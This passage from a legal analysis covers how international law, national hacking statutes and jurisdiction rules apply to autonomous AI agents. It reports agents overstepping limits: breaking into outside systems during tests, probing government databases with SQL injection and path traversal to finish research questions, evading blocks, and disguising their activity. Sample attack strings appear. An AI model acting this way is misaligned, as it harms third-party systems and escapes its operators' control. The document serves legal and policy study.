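States also disagree about whether a victim's allies may take countermeasures on its behalf. The question matters most to a country without the skill to trace or stop an agent. Estonia and Costa Rica would allow such countermeasures, France rejects them, and Canada has not seen enough State practice to accept them. Canada does allow other States to give a victim technical and legal help.

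### When a company ran the agent

A State may take countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act by another State. An intrusion by a private laboratory is not in itself such an act, however much harm it does, so countermeasures are much harder to justify. The affected State could take them only if the host State had breached its own duty, most likely by failing to stop an agent it knew about.

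CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* considers countermeasures against a State that fails to exercise due diligence, assuming that due diligence is a binding obligation. Britain denies that it is. On that view, Britain is not responsible for failing to restrain its own laboratories, but it also cannot take countermeasures against a host State that does nothing when a foreign laboratory's agent gets into British hospital networks.

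Even a proven failure by the host State may not justify disabling the laboratory's server. A countermeasure is meant to make the host State do its duty, but disabling the server does that duty for it. Switzerland accepts that a State may sometimes block the foreign computer from which an incident came, and Denmark accepts that a countermeasure may sometimes include action against a non-State actor, but both require the measure to target the responsible State. The affected State's argument is strongest if it cuts the connection and offers to restore it as soon as the host State takes control of the agent. Suspending a benefit owed to the host State would fit the rule better but would not stop the agent that night.

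### Necessity

A State that pleads necessity need not show that another State acted wrongfully. Under Article 25, its act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of another State. A State cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

The closest precedent for a runaway agent may be an oil spill. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. Britain had not been attacked, and it did not need to blame Liberia. It offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no State protested.

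CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* reproduces the positions of Germany and France. Germany considers that a State may invoke necessity before it has clearly established where an operation came from, and that large-scale loss of function can be a grave peril even if nobody is physically hurt. France would take only peaceful measures and treats each decision as a discretionary political one. The Government of Japan accepts the plea when a State meets the requirements of Article 25.

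Necessity is still hard to prove. In the Danube case, the International Court accepted that States can plead necessity but rejected Hungary's plea, partly because Hungary had helped cause the situation. As with force majeure, a State that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay for the damage it caused.

### Disabling a server while the agent is running

Suppose an AI agent is deleting records and locking out staff on the network of State B's regional hospitals. Investigators trace its commands to a rented server in State A. They do not know who rents the server, but State B's cyber agency could disable it remotely within minutes.

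B would first have to decide whether disabling the server breaches any obligation. The African Union would treat the necessary access as a violation of A's sovereignty. Britain, which recognises no rule of sovereignty, might see no breach and regard the operation as retorsion. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a short interruption might also fall below the threshold for a violation of sovereignty. A may disagree that the operation is lawful, so B would be wise to prepare a legal ground for excusing a breach.

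| Legal basis | What State B would need | If B does not know who runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A's consent | Permission from A's government, and action within its limits | No obstacle, provided that the server is in A |
| Retorsion | A lawful step, such as blocking the server's traffic on B's own networks | No obstacle |
| Countermeasure | A wrongful act by A, a call to comply, and a proportionate response | Unavailable, unless A knew of the agent and breached a duty to stop it |
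| Necessity | Grave and imminent peril, no other way to avert it, and no serious harm to others' essential interests | Still available, but B must show that disabling this server would help |

Necessity is B's most plausible excuse. Hospital care is very probably an essential interest, and the peril is grave if doctors cannot see which drugs their patients take. It would be harder for B to show that it had no other way to protect them. If the hospitals could disconnect from the internet and keep their patients safe with paper records, B would have to choose that, even if it were more expensive. B would also have to leave the matter to A's authorities if they could be reached and could stop the server in time.

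If B is unsure of the source, it might also disable a server that belongs to an innocent party, as with the application that OpenAI's agents took over to attack Hugging Face. That could shut down a business or disrupt one of A's own hospitals. The agent might have access to other machines and continue from them, in which case disabling one server would not avert the peril and the plea would fail.

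Germany would allow reconnaissance inside foreign systems to assess the side effects of a countermeasure, but only if the reconnaissance meets the requirements for countermeasures. This does not help B, because B has not established that A did anything wrong. B's safest course is to block the traffic at home, contact A at once and disable the server only if A does not respond and patients remain in danger. B should cut the server's connection without wiping its disks, which may hold the only record of who launched the agent.

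### Defences that strike back

An agent can do a lot of damage before officials find the right person to contact, so defenders increasingly rely on systems that act without waiting for approval. In a scenario from Balsillie Papers, a defence system on an electricity grid detects malicious commands and, within milliseconds, isolates part of the network, blocks outside traffic and sets up decoys. These actions take place on the grid's own network, though they may disrupt neighbouring operators in other countries.

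Striking back at the source is legally riskier. According to Stroppa, Mayhem, a prototype that won a 2016 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, was designed to identify where an intrusion came from and harm the attacker's system by exploiting weaknesses in its network.

Stroppa argues that States may cautiously use autonomous systems for retorsion, but that they cannot yet meet the conditions for countermeasures or necessity. In her view, the systems cannot judge whether an act was wrongful, which State was behind it or what response would be proportionate. Part of this argument is outdated, because current models can weigh technical evidence against other reports and explain their conclusions. But the agents in the 2026 tests often misjudged whether their targets were real, which is an easier question than whether a foreign government gave an order.

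Better judgement would not solve the procedural problem either, because Article 52 would still require a call on the other State to comply, and France requires a political decision each time it invokes necessity. Officials could approve a narrow response in advance, such as cutting off one identified server if the host State ignores a warning. Approving strikes in advance against whatever machine an attack appears to come from would abandon the case-by-case judgement that countermeasures and necessity both require.

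Private companies will operate most of these defences, according to Balsillie Papers. Only States may take countermeasures, so a power company whose system disables a foreign server cannot justify this as a countermeasure unless it is acting for its government.

Japan's active cyberdefence law, enacted in May 2025, lets officials strike back only under legal oversight and when necessary to prevent or mitigate serious incidents, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*. Kurosaki (2023), in *The International Legal Framework for Japan's Active Cyber Defense*, looks to countermeasures and necessity to justify active cyber defence. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* says the law lets agencies disrupt threats before they materialise. Countermeasures cannot justify acting that early,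 because the other State has not yet committed a wrongful act. Japan would have to rely on necessity and show that the peril was imminent.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted that its own models were behind it. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, that he had expected the first such incident to come from a criminal group. If the victim had been a foreign defence ministry, its government might have spent those five days considering retaliation for what was really a laboratory test.

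An agent's behaviour may make the mistake more likely. In the 2026 tests, some agents relayed traffic through other people's accounts or disguised what they had done. An analyst would normally take this as evidence of an experienced, hostile intruder.

The Czech Republic acknowledges that retaliating in error may itself be wrongful, and the State that was hit could then take countermeasures of its own. Brazil warns that attackers can disguise their identity and that the speed of cyber operations creates a high risk of escalation, possibly into physical conflict. If both sides had automated defences, they might exchange several strikes before their officials had spoken to each other.

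A State could also attack deliberately and then claim that a test had gone wrong. The affected State would need the operator's logs quickly to check the claim.

### What governments are building

The UN Global Mechanism on ICT (information and communications technology) security meets for two weeks a year, one in plenary and one in thematic groups, and decides everything by consensus, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). International law is one of its five subjects, but neither of its two thematic groups is devoted to it. Kurosaki reports that the United States opposed having one. Because it needs consensus, the Mechanism is unlikely to settle the disputes over sovereignty or due diligence soon.

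The most useful UN tool for a State in the middle of an incident is a directory of the officials to contact in each country. Russia called for improvements to the directory at the UN Global Mechanism's July 2026 session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). AI companies have only a consultative role in the Mechanism. They may apply to attend the plenary sessions, but an objection from a member State can hold up their accreditation, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Mechanism's thematic groups are scheduled to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

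The United States and China have taken a more direct step against the danger of misreading an accident. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American laboratory's agent strayed into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing before Beijing chose a response. This would work only if the laboratory had told Washington, and if Beijing believed the explanation. Nguyen, who worked on cyber discussions between the two countries for more than a decade, told Hendrix that trust had been low from the beginning. After the presidents met again in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race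 has a new front* (2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Because the Call sets no deadlines, a company could keep this promise and still send an alert too late to help a government decide how to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

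Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. A State that failed to disclose an incident would therefore not commit a wrongful act merely by breaking the compact, and the victim could not take countermeasures on that ground.

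## When does browsing or scanning by an agent become unlawful access?

Companies and private users run most AI agents, so national hacking laws apply to these agents more often than international law does. Nearly all hacking laws depend on whether access to a computer system was authorised, meaning permitted. An agent may go from opening a page to guessing a password in a single task, and countries disagree about which step is the first offence.

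### What authorisation means

The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) has around eighty parties. Each must make it a crime to access a computer intentionally and "without right". A party may limit the offence to people who get past a security measure or who have a dishonest purpose, so national laws can differ widely and still comply.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. Congress did not define authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that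 he had not broken the Act, because a person exceeds authorised access only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. It called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, but left open whether a gate has to be technical or can also be a contract or a policy.

The British offence is broader. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised without the consent of someone entitled to control access "of the kind in question". In 1999 the House of Lords considered an American Express employee who opened customer accounts that her employer had not assigned to her. The system let her in, but she had no authority to look at those accounts. In Britain, an instruction can therefore limit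 what access is authorised, even where no technical barrier does.

EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentionally accessing an information system without right "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. Permission can come from the owner or "another right holder" of the system or part of it. Member states may criminalise more than this minimum.

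| | United States | United Kingdom | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the intruder get past a barrier? | Probably, but its nature is unsettled | No | Yes, unless national law goes further |
| Must the intruder obtain anything? | Yes, information, for the basic offence | No | No |
| Is an unsuccessful try a crime? | Yes, as an attempt | Yes, as the full offence | Each member state decides |

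All three also require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to locate when an agent picks its own methods.

### Reading public pages

The leading American case concerns hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block its software. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage. The court reasoned that the public sections of websites "lack limitations on access", so accessing them cannot be unauthorised (quoted in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*).

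European law also does not treat an agent's request for an open page as unlawful access, because the offence requires infringing a security measure. British law has no such requirement, so a British defendant would have to rely on consent. A site owner gives consent by publishing the page and might withdraw it by telling a particular visitor to stay away. An operator who received such a notice and let the agent continue would face more legal risk in Britain than in California.

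Copyright and data protection law still apply to the material the agent copies, and hiQ later lost on other grounds.

### Ignoring robots.txt and terms of service

Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone but does not block access to them. "Robots Exclusion Protocol", the 2022 standard for the format, states that these rules "are not a form of access authorization". Ignoring the file is therefore very unlikely to be hacking in the United States or under the EU Directive, although the file can count as a reservation of rights against text and data mining in EU copyright law. In Britain, the file might help to show that an operator knew the site's owner objected.

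Terms of service are a harder case because the user has often agreed to them. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court worried that criminalising every breach of a computer-use policy would attach penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". That reasoning points strongly against prosecuting someone whose agent broke a website's terms, although the Court did not rule out that written terms alone could make access unauthorised. The recitals to the EU Directive state more clearly that a breach of a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. The British Act has no equivalent, and read literally it could cover a user who sends an agent to a site knowing that its terms forbid agents.

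Civil liability is the more realistic risk in all three places. A court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice let Ryanair restrict by contract how a price-comparison company used Ryanair's flight data, even if copyright and database law did not protect that data.

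### Using a customer's password

A customer might give an agent their password and tell it to shop for them, even though the shop does not want agents. In a comparable dispute, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit sided with the website. Power Ventures let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users willingly shared their Facebook accounts. The court held that Power lost its authorisation once Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. It compared Facebook to a bank, which can turn away a customer's friend even if the customer has lent the friend the key to a safe deposit box.

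Amazon used that precedent against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and buy them. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading Amazon's identification" of the agent, and it sued days later. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* to grant a preliminary injunction (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes from the ruling that an agent may break the law on a site that prohibits it "even where the user has granted the agent permission".

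The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The panel chose a different picture. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how it reasoned:

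1. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.
2. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Perplexity does not itself enter them.
4. The assistant cannot be the one who enters, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and a tool is not a person.
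5. That leaves the user, who enters with the assistant's help.

The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals.

The ruling does not decide whether a user's permission overrides an owner's objection, because the court found that Perplexity never accessed anything. *Power Ventures* is still good law, and it could apply in full to the many agents that run a browser on the developer's or operator's own server, since the company's machine then does contact the shop. Distinguishing agents by where the browser runs is a little arbitrary, because the customer asks for the same errand and the shop receives the same clicks, but it follows the wording of the statute, which punishes accessing a computer and not giving instructions.

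It may also prove unstable. In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman noted that Ticketmaster won in 2007 against a company whose customers apparently ran its ticket-buying software themselves. He expects courts to examine what each supplier does for its users and to impose liability past some "currently invisible line".

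On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continues in the district court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the ruling rests on those technical facts.

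Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its shop as well. Visitors who sent Muse there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That wording fits a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms with users. A customer may therefore be in breach of contract even if using the agent does not count as hacking.

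Neither British nor EU law settles in general whether a customer's permission is enough. A British court would have to decide whether the shop, the customer or both are "entitled to control access" to an account. Under the Directive, the customer might be a "right holder" of part of the system, and it is debatable whether an agent infringes a security measure by using a genuine password. Legislators have settled the question for banking. The EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, whose rules Britain kept, requires banks to let a licensed company read a customer's payment account if the customer agrees. The company must identify itself to the bank each time.

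### Evading a block

Website owners can try to keep agents out by blocking specific IP addresses, requiring CAPTCHAs, or filtering visitors by the browser name they report. An agent can often get around these measures by connecting from a different address or identifying itself as an ordinary browser.

American courts have disagreed about whether blocking a visitor makes that visitor's further access to a public website unlawful. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a CFAA claim against 3Taps, which had switched IP addresses to keep copying public advertisements after Craigslist blocked it and told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit later thought LinkedIn's public profiles were probably open to everyone, even though LinkedIn had blocked hiQ. On that view, requiring every visitor to log in makes a page private, but blocking one visitor does not.

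Under the EU Directive, the parties would argue over whether the block is a "security measure", which the Directive does not define. A firewall around an internal database plainly is one. A filter that rejects unfamiliar browser names on a public online shop is a less clear case, because it may be there to manage traffic or protect advertising income. In Britain, evading the block is not an element of the offence, but it is damaging evidence, because people rarely disguise a visit they believe is welcome.

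### Scanning ports

An agent scans for open services by trying a computer's ports, the numbered channels on which the computer accepts connections. Search engines for internet-connected devices do this continuously, and so do attackers looking for a way into a network.

In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia rejected a CFAA claim over a port scan because the scan had not impaired the company's network. The time the company spent investigating did not count as damage. In 2003, by contrast, Finland's Supreme Court convicted a man of attempted computer break-in for scanning a banking group's systems when he was 17, and he had to pay for the group's investigation. The EU Directive does not require member states to punish attempts at unlawful access, so the same scan may be a crime in some member states but not others.

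Any scan makes the other computer perform a function, which is one element of the British offence, but the offence also requires an intention to secure access to a program or data. Someone choosing a machine to break into has that intention, while someone counting how many machines run outdated software arguably does not. The Anthropic research model that scanned about 9,000 targets before entering one of them was looking for a way in, and at least some of those targets could easily have been in countries with a rule like Finland's.

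### Testing for flaws

The next step is to send input designed to make a system malfunction. One common method, SQL injection, adds database commands to an ordinary request. If a site takes the number of a US state as input and a visitor sends "1 OR 1=1", a badly written site treats this as a condition that is always true and may return every record. Another method, path traversal, adds "../" to an address to try to reach private folders outside the public one.

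Britain has convicted someone for probing a website without getting in. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, had donated to tsunami victims through the site and began to suspect that it was fraudulent. He typed "../../../" into the address, which set off the site's alarm. He did not get in and meant no harm, but in 2005 a magistrates' court fined him £400 because he had intended to gain access and knew he had no permission. In the United States, a prosecutor would have to charge such a failure as an attempt. A member state that applied only the minimum in the EU Directive could not charge it as unlawful access, although repeated probes that disrupted the site would be a different offence.

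### Agents that tried to break in while looking up facts

In September 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that agents had done much the same as Cuthbert, and worse, while working on ordinary research questions. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of a service that opens suspicious web addresses on a visitor's behalf. Agents had used it to reach parts of the internet that they could not reach directly. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive whose "save this page" function agents had used in the same way.

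The clearest case involves the US Department of Education, whose civil rights database received more than 200,000 requests from agents on 17 June. The data on the site appears to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial harassment. Google wrote the test, but that does not indicate that it ran the agents. For about 40 seconds the agents tried odd values in place of a state's number, such as 0, -1 and 999. They then tried an injection, "1 OR 1=1", which failed. The department later said it had seen no effect on its services.

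At Library and Archives Canada, the agents were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The archive recorded 899 requests, 13 of which contained attacks. Canada's security agency found "no indication" of a breach (Nichols, 2026, *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*).

Cable and colleagues are much surer of some culprits than of others.

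| Target | Dates in 2026 | What the agents tried | Evidence that they were OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | SQL injection, path traversal | Similar activity, but no direct link |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | A small number of probes | Direct link to a group of agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 13 attacks among 899 requests | Similar tactics and timing; the researchers "do not confidently attribute" the attempts |
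| US Department of Education | 17 June | SQL injection | More than 10,000 requests had a tag beginning "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | A small number of probes | Direct link to the same confirmed group |

Shared targets, tactics and timing are good circumstantial evidence for the direct links. The "oai" tag is suggestive, but anyone can add it to a web address. The Australian case has the strongest support. On the day the first report came out, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think their findings probably overlap with that incident. They saw no successful break-in, but their records are incomplete because agents could also have used private scans or other routes.

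The researchers also found agents working around access limits as early as 6 March, when one was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Weaker evidence of such workarounds dates back to November 2025. The pattern is consistent with agents having learned to escalate during training, but the researchers say it does not prove this.

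Most of the activity on American government sites stopped short of hacking. Cable and colleagues list the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states among the targets, and say agents sometimes broke explicit usage policies. A prosecution over those visits would be weak because it would rest on terms of service. The injections differ because the agents tried to get public data by defeating the filter through which the site releases it, and an agent that succeeds can reach whatever else the database holds.

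Relay services also make it harder to say who accessed a system. Read mechanically, the Amazon ruling would perversely make the Portuguese archive the intruder, because Arquivo.pt's machines contacted the Department of Education and the operator's did not. The ruling is better read as the Ninth Circuit's choice between a company and a customer who had asked for the visit. Here, no customer of the archive or the department had asked for anything. Canadian law avoids the problem because its main hacking offence covers anyone who obtains a computer service "directly or indirectly". The offence also requires that the person acted fraudulently, which would be hard to prove if the operator wanted only an answer about old divorces.

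### Research in good faith

The safest way for security researchers to look for flaws in a system is with the owner's permission. Many companies publish terms under which anyone may test their systems. An agent that follows those terms is authorised, but that authorisation does not extend to neighbouring systems that the terms don't cover.

Legal protection for security researchers who access systems without permission varies widely between countries. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith research, which it defined as access "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop the system's owner from suing. In 2023 Belgium put protection into law for researchers who mean no harm, do no more than they need to and promptly report what they find to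 the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal enacted a similar exemption in December 2025. The British Act was written without such a defence, although the security minister said in December 2025 that the government was working on one.

In Germany, a programmer investigating a fault for a client found a database password in plain text inside a supplier's software. He used it, discovered that he could see the data of many other businesses' customers, and told the supplier. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000. Password protection was enough to make his access unlawful, even though the supplier had hidden the password badly.

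These rules would not have helped the operators of the data-retrieval agents, which probed for flaws to finish a quiz and reported none to the sites. A laboratory that attacks a practice network is doing research, but the American policy covers access "solely" for good-faith testing and requires care to avoid harm. That is difficult to claim when an agent entered a stranger's server to capture a flag. The operator of a research agent has a better case if the agent stops at the first sign of a flaw and tells the system's owner, since most of these protections depend on restraint after the discovery.

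### When the police send the agent

A private agent that has the necessary permission needs nothing further for its access to be lawful. A police agent may have the website's permission and still be acting unlawfully towards another country, because police need that country's consent to enforce the law there, even remotely. Companies don't need this consent because they don't enforce the law. If a retailer's agent and a detective's agent use the same stolen password on the same foreign server, both may commit a crime there, but only the detective's agent also raises a dispute between governments.

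In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview and recorded the passwords the hackers typed. The agents then used the passwords to copy files from computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence. Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents for hacking.

In two situations, Article 32 of the Budapest Convention lets the authorities of one party access data stored in another without asking its government. Under paragraph (a), they may access publicly available data wherever it is stored. Under paragraph (b), they may use a computer on their own territory to access or receive data stored in another party if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person with lawful authority to disclose it to them. A detective's agent may therefore read public forum posts on a Romanian server, or open a witness's mailbox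 there if the witness freely agrees. It may not use a password that officers found on a suspect's phone if the suspect refused to let them use it. For that, the officers would need Romania's help or some other agreement.

The article gives private parties no rights, so it does not make scraping lawful or excuse a company that breaks a website's terms. It also does not bind countries outside the Convention, such as Russia and China, so a police agent cannot rely on it to access a server in Moscow, even with a willing witness.

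To apply either paragraph, somebody has to know which kind of data the investigator is about to open. An agent that behaved like the ones at the Department of Education would start by reading public records, which paragraph (a) covers. It would fall outside that paragraph as soon as it tried an injection, perhaps before any officer had noticed that the server was abroad.

Consent under paragraph (b) can also lead to the same dispute as Amazon's with Perplexity. The committee of parties to the Convention advised in 2014 that a service provider can seldom consent on its users' behalf, because it normally holds their data without controlling it. This suggests that police should ask the account holder. But if a witness lends police an account on a foreign shopping site that forbids agents, the witness's consent satisfies Article 32 only if the witness had lawful authority to disclose the data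 in that way. The site's operator may argue that its terms gave the witness no such authority.

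## Who can be prosecuted or sued, and in which country?

Suppose a company in California runs an agent that guesses a password, enters a pharmacy chain's server in Manchester and deletes customer records. Nobody at the company chose the server or knew about the break-in until the chain complained. Britain and the United States could both claim jurisdiction. Deciding who committed a crime is much harder, which helps explain why most of the legal action since the disclosures of July 2026 has been civil.

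### Which country's courts

Most hacking laws apply if either the hacker or the computer was in the country. In the United Kingdom, prosecutors must show a "significant link" with the part of the country that tries the case. For unauthorised access under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the link exists if either the accused or the computer holding the targeted data was there at the time of the act. Since 2015 it has also existed if a British national acted abroad and the act was a crime in that country too.

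The Manchester server therefore creates a significant link with England under section 1. If the chain kept its records only in Dublin, an American intruder would have no such link, even if every customer lived in England, because harm alone is not enough. Prosecutors would need to show that the agent had also reached a computer in England, or leave the case to Ireland.

The CFAA, the main American hacking law, applies more widely. It covers any "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine on the internet. Since 2001 the definition has expressly included computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications, so the Manchester server could easily qualify if the chain does business with American suppliers. The Act also applies to intruders abroad. In 2001 a federal court in Connecticut upheld charges against Aleksey Ivanov, one of the two Russians the FBI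 had lured to Seattle, because his intrusion from Russia took effect on computers in Connecticut.

International law does not rank these claims. The Budapest Convention, to which both countries belong, only tells them to consult each other where appropriate.

### What the cybercrime treaties add

The Budapest Convention requires each party to establish jurisdiction over hacking on its territory. Under the convention's explanatory report, this includes attacks on a computer in the territory by someone outside it. Parties must also establish jurisdiction over offences their nationals commit abroad, unless they have opted out. A party that refuses to extradite a suspect because of their nationality must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors.

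The UN Convention against Cybercrime would extend similar arrangements to countries outside the Budapest system. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. It gained more than seventy signatories, including Britain, the EU, China and Russia, at or soon after a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention is not yet in force because it needs forty ratifications and had almost none at the start of 2026.

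Under the UN treaty, a country may also claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of its nationals or the country itself. Countries would share electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear that governments will use this evidence sharing against critics, although the treaty lets a country refuse some requests. The treaty would do little for victims of agents from American laboratories unless the United States joined.

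### Getting the suspect and the logs

British prosecutors seeking extradition from the United States would have to name an engineer or executive, because companies cannot be extradited. Under the Budapest Convention, hacking is extraditable if both countries punish the conduct with a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison, unless they have agreed on a different threshold. The request would fail if American law did not treat that person's conduct as a crime.

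Courts can also refuse extradition for other reasons. American prosecutors accused Lauri Love of hacking government agencies, but in 2018 the High Court in London blocked his extradition, partly because of his health and partly because Britain could try him itself.

Prosecuting the company does not require extradition, but American courts do not generally enforce foreign criminal fines. A British court could try to collect the fine from property in Britain, but that may not work if the property belongs to a separate subsidiary.

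The operator's logs show what the agent did, and internal messages and records of alerts show what people knew. British police would normally request both through mutual legal assistance, in which one government gathers evidence for another. The request has to explain the offence and why the material matters, and the other government may refuse if, for example, it thinks helping would harm its essential interests. Because this process often takes months, the Budapest Convention lets police first ask, through contact points open around the clock, for the data to be preserved for at least sixty days.

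An agreement in force since 2022 lets British authorities send orders for data directly to American technology companies, but they may not use the agreement to target people in the United States. It would therefore be little help in investigating engineers at a Californian laboratory.

### Tool or missing intent?

Liability is clearest when a person has directed an agent at a victim, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. English and American law have long treated someone who sends an unwitting child to steal as the thief, and the same rule should apply to someone who uses software instead.

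In the test incidents, people launched the agents but chose none of the outside victims. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer experienced in hacking cases, told TechCrunch in an interview about OpenAI and Anthropic that an agent is not a "person" whose intent a court could examine. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a Justice Department policy under which American prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, "at the time of the defendant's conduct", the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at the Californian company knew that the agent was accessing the pharmacy's server.

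Some argue that a model is a tool and that the company that owns it is responsible for what it does. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, imagines a bot that robs a bank after its maker tells it to make as much money as possible, and argues that it would be absurd if this were not a crime. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, also expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems, but says it is too early to say whether anyone broke the law.

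A company can commit a federal crime through an employee because the law treats the employee's guilty mind as the company's. Software has no guilty mind to attribute to the company. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said at a Senate hearing that accounts of the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." But that replacement adds the guilty mind that the software lacks.

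Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it a "pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the attacks. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under current law.

The doctrine of transferred intent applies only to someone who intended a crime. For example, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. A prosecutor might argue that the testers also intended a break-in, just not this one, but they meant their agents to attack practice machines with the owners' permission, which is no crime.

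As these laws are now worded, the intent argument is stronger. Someone may still be responsible, since most careless accidents lead to compensation instead of prison. Under the Budapest Convention, a company must be liable if poor supervision by its leaders allows "a natural person acting under its authority" to commit hacking for its benefit. That covers badly supervised staff but, read literally, not badly supervised software.

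### Recklessness and repeated warnings

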